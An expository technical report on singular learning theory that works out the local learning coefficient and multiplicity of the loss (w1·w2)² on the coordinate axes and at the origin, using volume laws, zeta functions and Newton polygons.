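# The loss (w1·w2)²: learning coefficient and multiplicity on the axes and at the origin

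## The model and the two numbers to be computed

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe, who built the theory, showed that two numbers describe how complex such a model is when there is a lot of data. The learning coefficient λ replaces half the number of parameters, the measure used in ordinary statistics. The multiplicity m is a whole number that makes a smaller correction. Both have local versions, which are defined at a single best-fitting parameter setting and can differ between such settings.

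The loss K(w) = (w1·w2)² has two parameters, w1 and w2, and is zero on the coordinate axes. It is about the simplest function for which the pair (λ, m), the local learning coefficient and its multiplicity, varies from one zero to another. The pair is (1/2, 1) at every point of the axes except the origin, where it is (1/2, 2).

### A regression with one slope and two weights

The loss comes from a small regression problem. A modeller observes pairs (x, y) and supposes that

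y = w1·w2·x + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Only the slope w1·w2 affects the predictions, yet the model has two weights with which to produce it. One can read it as the smallest possible two-layer neural network, with one unit in each layer and no nonlinearity. Suppose that the true slope is 0, so that y is pure noise and x is of no use in predicting it.

Statisticians measure how far a setting of the weights lies from the truth by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the model's density. For one pair (x, y) that log ratio is

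½(y − w1·w2·x)² − ½y² = ½(w1·w2)²·x² − w1·w2·x·y.

For every x, y averages to 0, so the last term vanishes on average and leaves ½·E[x²]·(w1·w2)², where E[x²] is the average squared input. If E[x²] = 2 (for example, if x is √2 or −√2 with equal probability), the divergence is K(w) = (w1·w2)². Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, gives the general rule that, for Gaussian noise of variance σ², the divergence is the squared distance between the model's function and the true one, divided by 2σ².

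K is an excess loss. The expected negative log-likelihood, which training is meant to minimise, equals K(w) plus the entropy of the noise, about 1.419, which does not depend on the weights. Changing the spread of the inputs would multiply K by a constant, leaving λ and m unchanged.

### The zero set and its curvature

K is zero exactly when w1 = 0 or w2 = 0, so the best parameters form a cross. Every point on the cross describes the same distribution, a flat line plus noise. The best parameters form a cross only when the true slope is 0. For any other true slope t, they satisfy w1·w2 = t, which is a hyperbola with two smooth branches that never meet.

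Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, use the standard definition of a regular model: different parameters give different distributions, and the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how quickly the predicted distribution changes as the weights move, is positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular, and this one fails both. Its Fisher information at (w1, w2) has diagonal entries 2w2² and 2w1² and off-diagonal entries 2w1·w2, so the determinant is 4w1²w2² − 4w1²w2² = 0 at every point of the plane. The determinant is zero because the predictions stay the same when w1 grows by some factor and w2 shrinks by the same factor.

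The Hessian of K, its matrix of second derivatives, shows what this does to the shape of the loss. The derivatives are

∂²K/∂w1² = 2w2²,  ∂²K/∂w2² = 2w1²,  ∂²K/∂w1∂w2 = 4w1·w2.

At a point (a, 0) on the w1-axis, with a ≠ 0, the Hessian is diag(0, 2a²). The loss K is flat along the axis and has curvature 2a² across it, so the valley widens as a approaches 0. At the origin the Hessian is the zero matrix. Moving away from the origin, the loss grows as the fourth power of distance in every direction except along the axes, where it stays at zero. For example, a step of length 0.1 from the origin along the diagonal w1 = w2 raises K from 0 to 0.000025.

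### Why the Gaussian approximation fails

Bayesian model comparison needs integrals of the form ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw, where n is the number of data points. The usual tool is the Laplace approximation, which replaces K near its minimum by a quadratic bowl and so turns the integral into a Gaussian one. In d dimensions, with H the Hessian at the minimum and K = 0 there, it reads

∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw ≈ √((2π)^d / det H) · n^(−d/2).

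The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), with its penalty of (d/2)·log n, follows from this formula. But the formula requires det H ≠ 0, as Lin (2013) points out in *Singular Learning Theory Part II*. The determinant is 0·2a² = 0 at (a, 0) and 0·0 = 0 at the origin, so the right-hand side is infinite at both points, although the true integral over any ball is finite.

The failure on the axis is fairly mild. Around (a, 0) one can apply the Gaussian formula in the w2 direction alone, holding w1 fixed:

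∫ exp(−n·w1²·w2²) dw2 ≈ √(π/n) / |w1|.

Integrating this over a short interval of w1 around a gives a finite number times n^(−1/2). We would expect the power −1/2 from a model with one parameter, whereas the two-parameter formula has −1.

This fix does not work at the origin. The integral of 1/|w1| across w1 = 0 is infinite, and the Gaussian approximation that produced this factor fails once |w1| falls to about 1/√n, because the Gaussian in w2 is then as wide as a ball of radius 1. The integral therefore has to be cut off at |w1| ≈ 1/√n, which gives a factor of log n.

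Because det H is zero everywhere on the cross, log det H, a popular measure of the flatness of a trained network's minimum, is undefined there. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) accept the Laplace expansion behind this measure for a very benign kind of degeneracy, but they call the measure itself ill-defined for neural networks.

### The volume law

The alternative is to stop fitting a bowl and count how much of parameter space is nearly as good as the best point. Take a best parameter w* and a closed ball centred on it. For a tolerance ε > 0, let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball with K below ε. Lau and colleagues, adapting a theorem of Watanabe's, define the local learning coefficient and the local multiplicity by the way this volume shrinks:

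V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0,

where c is a positive constant. Exactly one rational number λ and one positive whole number m make the law true. The constant c depends on the size of the ball, and it plays no further part.

When m = 1, multiplying the tolerance ε by some factor multiplies the volume by that factor to the power λ. If λ = 1/2, for example, dividing the tolerance by 100 divides the volume by 10. Halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the number needed to specify the parameters. A small λ therefore means that many parameters are near-best and the model is effectively simple. When m = 2, the volume shrinks a little more slowly. Between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, a volume proportional to ε^(1/2) falls tenfold, but one proportional to ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) falls only fivefold, because the logarithm doubles. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*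 (Larsson, 2026) accordingly ranks one point as more singular than another if its λ is smaller or, when the λ's are equal, if its m is larger.

On this loss, the multiplicity at a point can depend on the size of the ball around it. Lau and colleagues require only that w* have the lowest loss in its ball. K is never negative and is zero on the cross, so every ball around a point of the cross meets this condition, including the ball of radius 1 around (0.1, 0). That ball contains the origin, so its volume law has the origin's multiplicity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses a sufficiently small neighbourhood, and Larsson uses a sufficiently small ball. For (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, this means a radius below |a|. The learning coefficient and multiplicity then depend only on the point.

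The pair (λ, m) also does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues show that a smooth, invertible change of variables can alter c but not λ or m, because it stretches volumes near w* by a factor that stays between two positive constants. Curvature does depend on the coordinates. Replacing (w1, w2) by (s·w1, w2/s) leaves every prediction unchanged, but it moves (a, 0) to (s·a, 0) and multiplies the curvature in the w2 direction by s².

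The volume law also shows that the constant factor b from the inputs doesn't change the learning coefficient or the multiplicity. The points where b·K is below ε are the points where K is below ε/b. Replacing ε with ε/b in the law multiplies the leading term by the constant b^(−λ). It also adds log b to log(1/ε), which makes no difference in the limit. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves the stronger result that two non-negative functions have the same two numbers whenever each is at most a constant multiple of the other.

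### The zeta function

The second definition looks quite different and is often easier to calculate with. For a complex number z, set

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z dw,

with the integral over the same small ball. Bayesian treatments include the prior density in this integral, but a prior that is smooth and positive at w* affects neither number. When z has a positive real part, K^z is small near the zero set and the integral is finite. As z moves to the left past 0, K^z grows without limit near the zero set, and eventually the integral diverges. The formula for ζ still makes sense beyond that point, by analytic continuation, except at isolated values called poles, where it becomes infinite. For a loss such as K the poles are all real, negative and rational. The largest of them is −λ, and its order, meaning the power of (z + λ) in the denominator, is m.

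Both definitions depend on how the ball's volume is distributed over values of the loss. Let v(t) be the volume per unit of loss at level t, which Watanabe calls the state density. V(ε) is the integral of v from 0 to ε, and the zeta function is the integral of v(t) weighted by t^z. When z is negative, the weight goes to infinity as t goes to 0. As z decreases, ζ first diverges when the weight grows fast enough to offset the shrinking of V(t), so we can find how fast V(ε) shrinks from that value of z.

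A short calculation shows the match. If V(ε) = ε^λ for ε up to 1, then v(t) = λ·t^(λ−1) and

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z·λ·t^(λ−1) dt = λ/(z + λ), with t running from 0 to 1,

which has a pole of order 1 at −λ. An extra factor log(1/t) in v turns 1/(z + λ) into 1/(z + λ)², and each further factor raises the order by one more. This is why m − 1 logarithms in the volume go with a pole of order m. Lin puts it in terms of transforms: ζ is the Mellin transform of v, and ∫ exp(−nK) dw is its Laplace transform, so each one determines the behaviour of the other. The match goes beyond the leading term. In *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* (2026), the poles of the local zeta function supply every exponent in the full expansion of V(ε).

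Authors differ on the sign of the exponent. This report follows Watanabe, as do Lau and colleagues, in using K^z, which gives negative poles. Lin and Graziani integrate K^(−z), so that λ itself is the smallest pole, and they write θ for the multiplicity. Conventions also differ by a factor of 2, which is more likely to cause mistakes. Algebraic geometers call λ the real log canonical threshold, and they often compute it for the functions whose squares make up K, with exponent −z/2 on the sum of squares, which doubles the answer. In Lin's slides, the function (xy)² has the pair (1/2, 2), while the ideal generated by xy has the pair (1, 2). Both pairs are correct and describe the same geometry.

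### A regular model for comparison

A two-parameter model without degeneracy illustrates the definitions in the ordinary case. Let y = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + noise, where the two inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and mean square 2, and both true slopes are 0. The excess loss is then w1² + w2², which is zero only at the origin. The Hessian there is diag(2, 2), with determinant 4.

In the ball of radius 1, the points with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε exactly and the pair is (1, 1). The zeta function agrees. In polar coordinates it is

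ζ(z) = ∫ r^(2z)·2πr dr = π/(z + 1), with r running from 0 to 1,

which has a simple pole at −1. The Laplace approximation works here too: √((2π)²/4)·n^(−1) = π/n, which is the exact value of the integral over the whole plane. In every regular model λ is d/2 and m is 1, so λ just counts parameters and divides by two. The product model also has two parameters, and its λ is half as large.

### Why both numbers are wanted

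In Bayesian statistics the marginal likelihood is the probability of the data averaged over the prior on the parameters, and the free energy F is minus its logarithm. A lower free energy means that the data favour a model, or a region of its parameter space, more strongly. For large n, Watanabe's theorem gives

F = n·L + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + bounded terms,

where L is the average loss on the data at the best parameter. The theorem has technical conditions. The loss must be an analytic function, and the log-likelihood ratios must satisfy a bound on their variance which, as Lau and colleagues note, holds automatically when the model contains the true distribution. This regression does contain it, at slope 0.

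The term n·L measures fit, and λ·log n penalizes complexity. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and the log log n term disappears, which leaves the BIC penalty. A multiplicity m above 1 lowers the free energy slightly. All the best parameters give the same predictions, so n·L is the same everywhere on the cross, and λ is the same too. Among the terms that grow with n, only the log log n term, which depends on m, differs between the origin and the rest of the axes.

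The main text of Lau and colleagues gives the expansion as n·L + λ·log n, with a remainder smaller than log log n. This is accurate when m = 1. At the origin of this loss, it omits a −log log n term, so the version in their appendix, which includes that term, is needed.

### Where the ideas come from

The mathematics is older than its use in statistics. Vladimir Arnold, Sabir Gusein-Zade and Alexander Varchenko studied integrals such as ∫ exp(−nK) dw in singularity theory. According to the slides by Lin, they obtained the rule for K equal to a product of powers of the coordinates in 1974. Their 1985 book set out the general theory. Varchenko showed in 1976 how to read λ off a polygon drawn from the exponents of a two-variable function. Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964 that a suitable change of variables locally turns any such K into a product of powers, which extends the rule to the general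 case.

Watanabe connected these ideas to statistics in 1998. He defined the learning coefficient in a 2001 paper and gave the full theory in his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. His coefficient describes a whole parameter space. Lau and colleagues defined a local version for individual minima, because a trained neural network is at one minimum and nobody can survey the rest. They also proposed a way to estimate it by sampling. The global coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, as Furman and Lau explain.

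Statisticians have found exact values of λ only for particular families, including some mixture models and linear networks of any depth, because for most models the change of variables that Hironaka's theorem guarantees is too laborious to find. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues present what they believe is the first algorithm that always terminates and finds the local λ of any polynomial in two variables. The loss (w1·w2)² is an easy case because it is already a product of powers of its coordinates, so its learning coefficient and multiplicity can be computed with elementary integrals.

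## Computing the two numbers directly, on an axis and at the origin

School calculus is enough to find (λ, m) for this loss, from either the volume law or the zeta function. K(w) < ε exactly when |w1·w2| < √ε, so V(ε) is the area of a cross-shaped region around the axes. The region lies between the hyperbolas w1·w2 = ±√ε, and the chosen neighbourhood cuts off its arms.

Squares with sides parallel to the axes make the integrals easier than the balls used in the volume law, and they give the same pair. A square of half-side δ contains the disc of radius δ and fits inside the disc of radius √2·δ, so its V(ε) lies between those of the two discs. When both discs have the same pair, the square has it too.

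The neighbourhood must be bounded. Over the whole plane, the region |w1·w2| < √ε has infinite area because its arms get thinner too slowly as they extend outwards. David Kewei Lin ran into this problem in *Understanding the fundamental integral in singular learning* when he tried to integrate exp(−N·x·y) over the entire positive quadrant, where the integral is infinite. The slides cited earlier, by a different Lin, state a rule for such integrals without restricting the region, but the rule holds only on bounded regions.

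### A point on an axis

Take the point (a, 0) with a > 0, and the box in which w1 runs from a−δ to a+δ and w2 from −δ to δ. Let δ be less than a, so that w1 stays positive. For a given w1, the near-best points are those with |w2| < √ε/w1, which form a vertical segment of length 2√ε/w1. If every such segment fits inside the box, the area is the integral of the lengths:

V(ε) = ∫ (2√ε/w1) dw1 = 2√ε·log((a+δ)/(a−δ)), with w1 running from a−δ to a+δ.

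The segments are longest at the left edge of the box, where they reach a height of √ε/(a−δ). They stay inside the box if this height is at most δ, so the formula is exact for √ε up to δ(a−δ). In that range V(ε) is a constant times ε^(1/2), with no logarithm, so the learning coefficient is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 1. Reflecting the plane across an axis or swapping the two weights leaves K unchanged, so every point on the axes except the origin has the same two values.

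For the point (1, 0) and δ = 1/2, the formula gives V(ε) = 2√ε·log 3, or about 2.197·√ε, for ε up to 1/16.

Choosing δ = a/2 maximizes δ(a−δ) at a²/4. The law then holds for ε up to a⁴/16, the largest limit for any box of this kind. This limit is 0.0625 when a = 1 and 0.00000625 when a = 0.1. Halving a divides it by 16. The volume at a given ε does not depend on a, since (a+δ)/(a−δ) is always 3.

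Above the limit, the segments near the left edge stick out of the box and have to be cut off at height δ. For √ε between δ(a−δ) and δ(a+δ) the area is

V(ε) = 2√ε·(1 + log(δ(a+δ)/√ε)) − 2δ(a−δ),

which does contain a logarithm of ε. At coarse tolerances, then, an axis point close to the origin has a volume law much like the origin's own, which matters for samplers because they work at a finite tolerance.

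The zeta function over the same box splits into a product of two one-dimensional integrals, because K^z = |w1|^(2z)·|w2|^(2z):

ζ(z) = [(a+δ)^(2z+1) − (a−δ)^(2z+1)]/(2z+1) · 2δ^(2z+1)/(2z+1).

There is a trap here. The factor 2z+1 appears twice in the denominator, which looks like a double pole at z = −1/2. But the numerator of the w1 factor is also zero there, and the factor as a whole tends to the finite value log((a+δ)/(a−δ)). Only the w2 factor has a pole, so near z = −1/2

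ζ(z) ≈ log((a+δ)/(a−δ))/(z + 1/2).

The pole is simple, which agrees with the volume. The constants agree too. In the last section, a volume of ε^λ corresponded to a zeta function λ/(z+λ). Here, multiplying the volume constant 2·log((a+δ)/(a−δ)) by λ = 1/2 gives the numerator.

A formula for smooth sets of best parameters gives another check. *An Asymptotic Approximation of the Marginal Likelihood for General Markov Models* (Zwiernik, 2010) gives the result for a model with d parameters whose likelihood is highest on a sufficiently regular set of dimension d′: the coefficient of log n is (d − d′)/2, and there is no log log n term. Near (a, 0) the best parameters form a line in a plane, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2.

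### A box that reaches the origin

As δ grows towards a, the constant log((a+δ)/(a−δ)) goes to infinity and the range of tolerances for which the formula holds shrinks to zero. When δ > a, the box contains the origin, and the area needs a new calculation.

Consider first the part of a box with w1 between 0 and R and |w2| at most δ. For w1 below √ε/δ, every point of the box is near-best, which gives an area of 2δ·√ε/δ = 2√ε. For larger w1, the segments of length 2√ε/w1 fit, and they add 2√ε·log(Rδ/√ε). Altogether this part contributes

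2√ε·(1 + log(Rδ/√ε)), for √ε up to Rδ.

A box centred on (a, 0) with δ > a extends a distance a+δ to the right of the origin and δ−a to the left. Adding the two parts gives

V(ε) = 2√ε·(log(1/ε) + 2 + log(δ²(δ²−a²))), for √ε up to δ(δ−a).

The log(1/ε) term means m = 2, as in the earlier example of a ball of radius 1 around (0.1, 0). For a box of half-side 1 around that point, the bracket is log(1/ε) + 1.99, compared with log(1/ε) + 2 for the same box centred on the origin. The exponent λ is still correct, so checking it alone would not reveal the wrong multiplicity.

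If δ = a, the origin lies on the edge of the box. Only the right-hand part remains, with R = 2a, and the logarithm still appears, with half the coefficient. A correct local calculation therefore requires δ < a.

### The origin

For the box [−1, 1]² both halves have R = 1 and δ = 1, so

V(ε) = 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)), for ε up to 1.

At ε = 1 this is 4, the area of the whole box. For small ε the logarithm is much larger than the 1, and V(ε) is close to 2√ε·log(1/ε). So the learning coefficient at the origin is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

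Ganev's *Notes on Flatness and the Real Log Canonical Threshold* gives a general formula that we can use to check this one. For the function x^k·y^k, the area is ε^(1/k)·(k − log ε)/k, which for k = 2 is √ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε)). This is a quarter of the value above because, although Ganev sets up the problem on [−1, 1]², the formula counts only the quadrant where x and y are both positive. The other three quadrants have the same area.

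If the box has half-side δ instead of 1, the area becomes 4√ε·(1 + ½·log(1/ε) + 2·log δ). The size of the box affects only the term without log(1/ε), so the leading term, 2√ε·log(1/ε), is the same for every box around the origin. At an axis point, however, the leading constant depends on the ratio of δ to a.

The zeta function over [−1, 1]² is again a product, this time of two equal factors:

ζ(z) = (∫ |w|^(2z) dw)² = (2/(2z+1))² = 4/(2z+1)², with w running from −1 to 1.

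Nothing cancels, so z = −1/2 is a double pole. The state density v(t), the derivative of V, gives the same result. Differentiating 4√t + 2√t·log(1/t) gives v(t) = log(1/t)/√t, and integrating t^z·v(t) from 0 to 1 gives 1/(z + 1/2)² = 4/(2z+1)².

### Where the logarithm comes from

In the quadrant where both weights are positive, the near-best region has height √ε/w1. We can split the range of w1 into bands from 1/2 to 1, 1/4 to 1/2, 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. Each band is half as wide as the one before, but the region is twice as tall there, so its area in each band is the same, √ε·log 2.

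The bands stop at w1 = √ε, where the height √ε/w1 reaches the top of the box. There are log₂(1/√ε) bands between 1 and √ε, each with area √ε·log 2, so their total area is ½·√ε·log(1/ε). The leftover strip, with w1 below √ε, adds √ε. At ε = 0.0001, there are about 6.6 bands with an area of 0.0069 each, and the strip has an area of 0.01. The total is 0.056 per quadrant, or 0.224 for all four.

Reducing ε by a factor of 4 halves the height of each band, which gives the factor ε^(1/2), and adds one more band. The extra bands make m equal to 2. Around an axis point, w1 runs only from a−δ to a+δ, which covers log₂((a+δ)/(a−δ)) bands, or about 1.6 when δ = a/2. This number doesn't depend on ε, so there is no logarithm.

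The same area can also be split symmetrically into a central square and four arms along the axes. Every point with |w1| and |w2| both below ε^(1/4) is near-best, and these points form a square of area exactly 4√ε. The arms hold the remaining 2√ε·log(1/ε). The square's share of the near-best area is 30 per cent at ε = 10⁻², 18 per cent at 10⁻⁴ and 13 per cent at 10⁻⁶. Most of the volume behind the larger multiplicity is therefore in the arms. David Kewei Lin found the same for the integral of exp(−N·x·y) over a square, where the part that grows like log N comes from the "legs" along the axes and the corner adds only a term without a logarithm.

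If the true slope t is not 0, the loss is proportional to (w1·w2 − t)², which limits the number of bands in a similar way. For small positive t, the near-best area in [−1, 1]² is close to 4√ε·log(1/t) once √ε is much smaller than t. The area still scales as ε^(1/2) with no log(1/ε) factor, but the constant 4·log(1/t) grows without limit as t goes to 0.

### How slowly the exponent appears

A common way to measure λ is to plot log V against log ε and take the slope. At an axis point the slope is exactly 1/2 for every ε in the range of the formula. At the origin it is

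½ − 1/(2 + log(1/ε)),

which approaches 1/2 very slowly. The table compares the box [−1, 1]² around the origin with the box of half-side 1/2 around (1, 0).

| ε | V, origin | V/√ε, origin | Slope, origin | V, point (1, 0) | V/√ε, point (1, 0) | Slope, point (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.321 | 13.21 | 0.349 | 0.2197 | 2.197 | 0.500 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.2242 | 22.42 | 0.411 | 0.02197 | 2.197 | 0.500 |
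| 10⁻⁶ | 0.03163 | 31.63 | 0.437 | 0.002197 | 2.197 | 0.500 |

λ is no smaller at the origin than on the axis, but someone who assumed that m = 1 would conclude that it is, because a straight line through the last two origin values has slope 0.43. The slope reaches 0.49 only when ε is about 10⁻⁴³.

If λ is already known, dividing the volume by √ε is a better test. The quotient stays at 2.197 at the axis point. At the origin it is 4 + 2·log(1/ε), so it rises by 9.21 each time ε falls by a factor of 100.

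*On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* gives a general procedure for functions of complex variables, and the same steps work here. The exponent λ is the limit of log V/log ε. Given λ, the multiplicity is the only whole number p for which V/(ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(p−1)) converges to a finite nonzero value. At the origin, p = 1 gives the growing quotients in the table. With p = 2 the quotients are 2.87, 2.43 and 2.29, approaching 2, and with p = 3 they go to zero. In practice the exponent is hard to find this way, because log V/log ε is still only 0.25 at ε = 10⁻⁶, far from its limit of 1/2.

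### The rule for monomials

The calculation with the zeta function works for any loss that is a product of powers of the coordinates. Suppose that K = w1^k1 ··· wd^kd on the unit box where all coordinates lie between 0 and 1, and that the volume carries a weight w1^h1 ··· wd^hd. Such a weight can come from the prior or from a change of variables. The zeta function splits into d factors:

ζ(z) = ∫ w1^(k1·z + h1) dw1 ··· ∫ wd^(kd·z + hd) dwd = 1/(k1·z + h1 + 1) ··· 1/(kd·z + hd + 1).

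The factor for coordinate i has a pole at z = −(hi + 1)/ki, or no pole at all if ki = 0. The largest pole of the product belongs to the coordinate with the smallest ratio, and its order is the number of coordinates that share this ratio. Therefore

λ = the smallest value of (hi + 1)/ki, and m = the number of times this smallest value occurs.

Zwiernik carries out this calculation on a small box around the origin. Lin states the rule with a smooth density that is positive at the origin, and proves it by expanding the density in a Taylor series. Each term after the constant one raises at least one of the powers hi, which moves that coordinate's pole to the left, so these terms cannot produce a larger pole or increase the order of the largest one.

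For (w1·w2)² at the origin, both k's are 2 and both h's are 0, so both ratios are 1/2 and the pair is (1/2, 2). At an axis point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, setting u = w1 − a gives K = (a+u)²·w2². Near u = 0, the factor (a+u)² stays between two positive constants, so it affects neither number. The remaining factor w2² has the single ratio 1/2, so the pair is (1/2, 1). In both cases K is already in normal crossing form, a product of powers times a function that is nonzero near the point.

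Ganev works with 1/λ, which he calls the flatness of a function at a point. For a monomial without a weight, the flatness is the largest exponent. The flatness of (w1·w2)² is 2 at every point on the axes, so it does not distinguish the origin from the other points.

With unequal exponents the logarithm disappears. For w1²·w2⁴ the ratios are 1/2 and 1/4, and the pair at the origin is (1/4, 1). Ganev's formula for unequal exponents k1 and k2 gives the area in one quadrant as

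[k2·ε^(1/k2) − k1·ε^(1/k1)]/(k2 − k1),

which is 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) in this example. As k1 approaches k2, the numerator and the denominator both go to zero. The limit is the derivative of k·ε^(1/k) with respect to k, namely ε^(1/k)·(1 + log(1/ε)/k). At k = 2 this is the quadrant area found earlier. The logarithm is thus what remains when two different powers of ε merge into one.

A weight can have the same effect. Suppose the prior density is proportional to |w1| near the origin. Then h1 = 1, the ratios are 1 and 1/2, and the pair drops to (1/2, 1). Direct integration over [−1, 1]² confirms this, giving a weighted volume of 4√ε − 2ε, with no logarithm. The weight removes most of the volume in the arms along the w2-axis, and the bands that used to have equal volume now shrink as w1 gets smaller. This is why the prior must be positive at the point for the unweighted pair to apply.

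Lin proves a version of the rule for combining functions of separate variables. If f depends on one group of variables and g on another, the λ of the product f·g is the smaller of their λ's. When the λ's are equal, the multiplicities m1 and m2 add. For a sum f + g of non-negative functions, the λ's add and the multiplicity is m1 + m2 − 1. On a line, w² has the pair (λ, m) = (1/2, 1), so the product w1²·w2² has (1/2, 2) and the sum w1² + w2² has (1, 1), which matches the regular model in the last section.

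### Checking with the Newton polygon

Varchenko's method obtains the same numbers from the Newton polygon of K. To construct the polygon, we first plot a point for every monomial in K, using its exponents as coordinates. We then add everything above and to the right of these points and take the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all of this. If the diagonal (t, t) from (0, 0) first meets the polygon at t = l, then λ = 1/l. The multiplicity is 2 if the meeting point is a corner and 1 if it lies inside an edge.

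At the origin, K has the single monomial w1²·w2², which gives the point (2, 2). The polygon is the quadrant above and to the right of it. The diagonal enters the polygon at this corner, so l = 2 and the pair is (1/2, 2). Lin (2011), in *Singular Learning Theory*, applies the method to the product xy, where the corner is at (1, 1), and finds a distance of 1 and a multiplicity of 2.

At an axis point, with u = w1 − a as before, K expands to

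a²·w2² + 2a·u·w2² + u²·w2².

The points are (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the polygon consists of everything at height 2 or more. The diagonal again enters at (2, 2), but this point now lies in the middle of a horizontal edge, so the pair is (1/2, 1).

The method applies only if, for each corner and each bounded edge, the terms of K whose points lie on it form a polynomial with no critical points at which all the coordinates are nonzero. Monomials always meet this condition. For example, the derivative of w1²·w2² with respect to w1 is 2w1·w2², which is nonzero away from the axes.

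Rotating the plane by 45 degrees shows why the condition is there. With u = (w1 + w2)/√2 and v = (w1 − w2)/√2, the same loss becomes

K = ¼·(u² − v²)² = ¼·u⁴ − ½·u²·v² + ¼·v⁴.

The points (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4) lie on one line, so the polygon has an edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The diagonal meets this edge at its midpoint, which suggests the pair (1/2, 1). This is wrong, because a rotation cannot change the pair. The nondegeneracy condition fails because the polynomial on the edge is K itself, and both of its first partial derivatives vanish on the lines u = v and u = −v.

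Lin shows that in such cases the polygon still gives an upper bound, in the ordering of pairs described below. His software relies on this. For a model of a three-by-three contingency table with two hidden groups, it first returned (8, 1), with a warning that this was only an upper bound. After a change of variables that left nothing but monomials, it returned (6, 2). (These values follow the convention for ideals, which doubles λ.)

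### Which pair counts for a whole region

A region usually contains many points with different pairs, so we need a rule for the region as a whole. In Lin's ordering, (λ1, m1) is larger than (λ2, m2) if λ1 > λ2, or if λ1 = λ2 and m1 < m2. This ordering follows the size of λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n for large n, the complexity part of the free energy. For equal λ, a higher multiplicity makes this quantity smaller, so (1/2, 2) is smaller than (1/2, 1).

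The pair of a closed and bounded region is then the smallest pair found among its points. To prove this, Lin covers the region with finitely many small neighbourhoods and splits the integral among them. Each neighbourhood contributes a volume that follows the law at its point, and the one that shrinks most slowly dominates as ε goes to 0. The contributions are positive, so they cannot cancel. Points where K is above zero contribute nothing at small ε, and Lin gives them λ = ∞.

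In the box [−1, 1]², the pair (learning coefficient, multiplicity) is (1/2, 1) on four open segments of the axes and (1/2, 2) at the origin, so the box has the pair (1/2, 2). Every bounded region with the origin in its interior has the same pair.

The rule describes the limit as ε → 0, and convergence to it is slow. The part of [−1, 1]² outside the square of half-side 0.1 around the origin has near-best area 8√ε·log 10, or about 18.4·√ε. This is 58 per cent of the total near-best area at ε = 10⁻⁶ and still 31 per cent at ε = 10⁻¹².

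When the origin is on a region's boundary, the pair can depend on the region's shape. The square where both weights lie between 0 and 1 contains a quarter of the full area and keeps the pair (1/2, 2). The wedge between the lines w2 = w1/2 and w2 = 2·w1, with both weights positive, meets the axes only at the origin. Its near-best area is √ε·log 2 for small ε, so its pair is (1/2, 1). The number of bands doesn't grow as ε shrinks because the wedge has no arms along the axes.

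Lin illustrates this effect with the function x·y² on two triangles that form a square with a corner at the origin. On the triangle where x ≤ y, λ is 2/3, and on the triangle where y ≤ x, it is 1/2. The function vanishes fastest near the line y = 0, which lies along the edge of the triangle where y ≤ x. A statistician who constrains weights by inequalities therefore has to check which part of the neighbourhood remains.

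### Conventions that change the numbers

A direct calculation confirms the pair (1, 2) that the last section gave for the ideal generated by w1·w2, that is, the set of all functions of the form w1·w2 times another analytic function. With the exponent −z/2 used for ideals, the zeta function is

∫ (w1²·w2²)^(−z/2) dw = ∫ |w1·w2|^(−z) dw = 4/(1 − z)² over [−1, 1]²,

with a double pole at z = 1. Halving the first number gives the learning coefficient, and the multiplicity needs no conversion. The advantage of ideals is that one can replace a set of generators by any other set that generates the same ideal, without changing the pair.

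For complex x and y, *On the Divisorial Geometry of Volume Asymptotics of Sublevel Sets* gives the volume of the set where |x·y| < ε as proportional to ε²·log(1/ε). The corresponding real area is 4ε·(1 + log(1/ε)). The power of ε doubles because a complex number has two real dimensions. For fixed x, the set of y with |y| < ε/|x| is a disc of area π·ε²/|x|² in the complex case and a segment of length 2ε/|x| in the real case. Integrating the disc's area over |x| ≤ 1, with its radius capped at 1, gives a complex volume of π²ε²·(1 + 2·log(1/ε)).

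| Function and variables | Points counted | Leading volume | Pair by the usual convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = (w1·w2)², real | K < ε | 2√ε·log(1/ε) | (1/2, 2) |
| Ideal generated by w1·w2, real | \|w1·w2\| < ε | 4ε·log(1/ε) | (1, 2) |
| w1·w2, complex | \|w1·w2\| < ε | 2π²ε²·log(1/ε) | (1, 2) |

The complex threshold is 1 and not 2 because its zeta function integrates |f|^(−2s), and the 2 in the exponent offsets the doubled dimension. With this adjustment, the real and complex thresholds agree for monomials, but not in general. Zwiernik cites a result of Saito's that the real threshold is never below the complex one, and gives the example x² + y² + z², whose real threshold is 3/2 and complex threshold is 1. Software and tables for complex thresholds can therefore give wrong learning coefficients.

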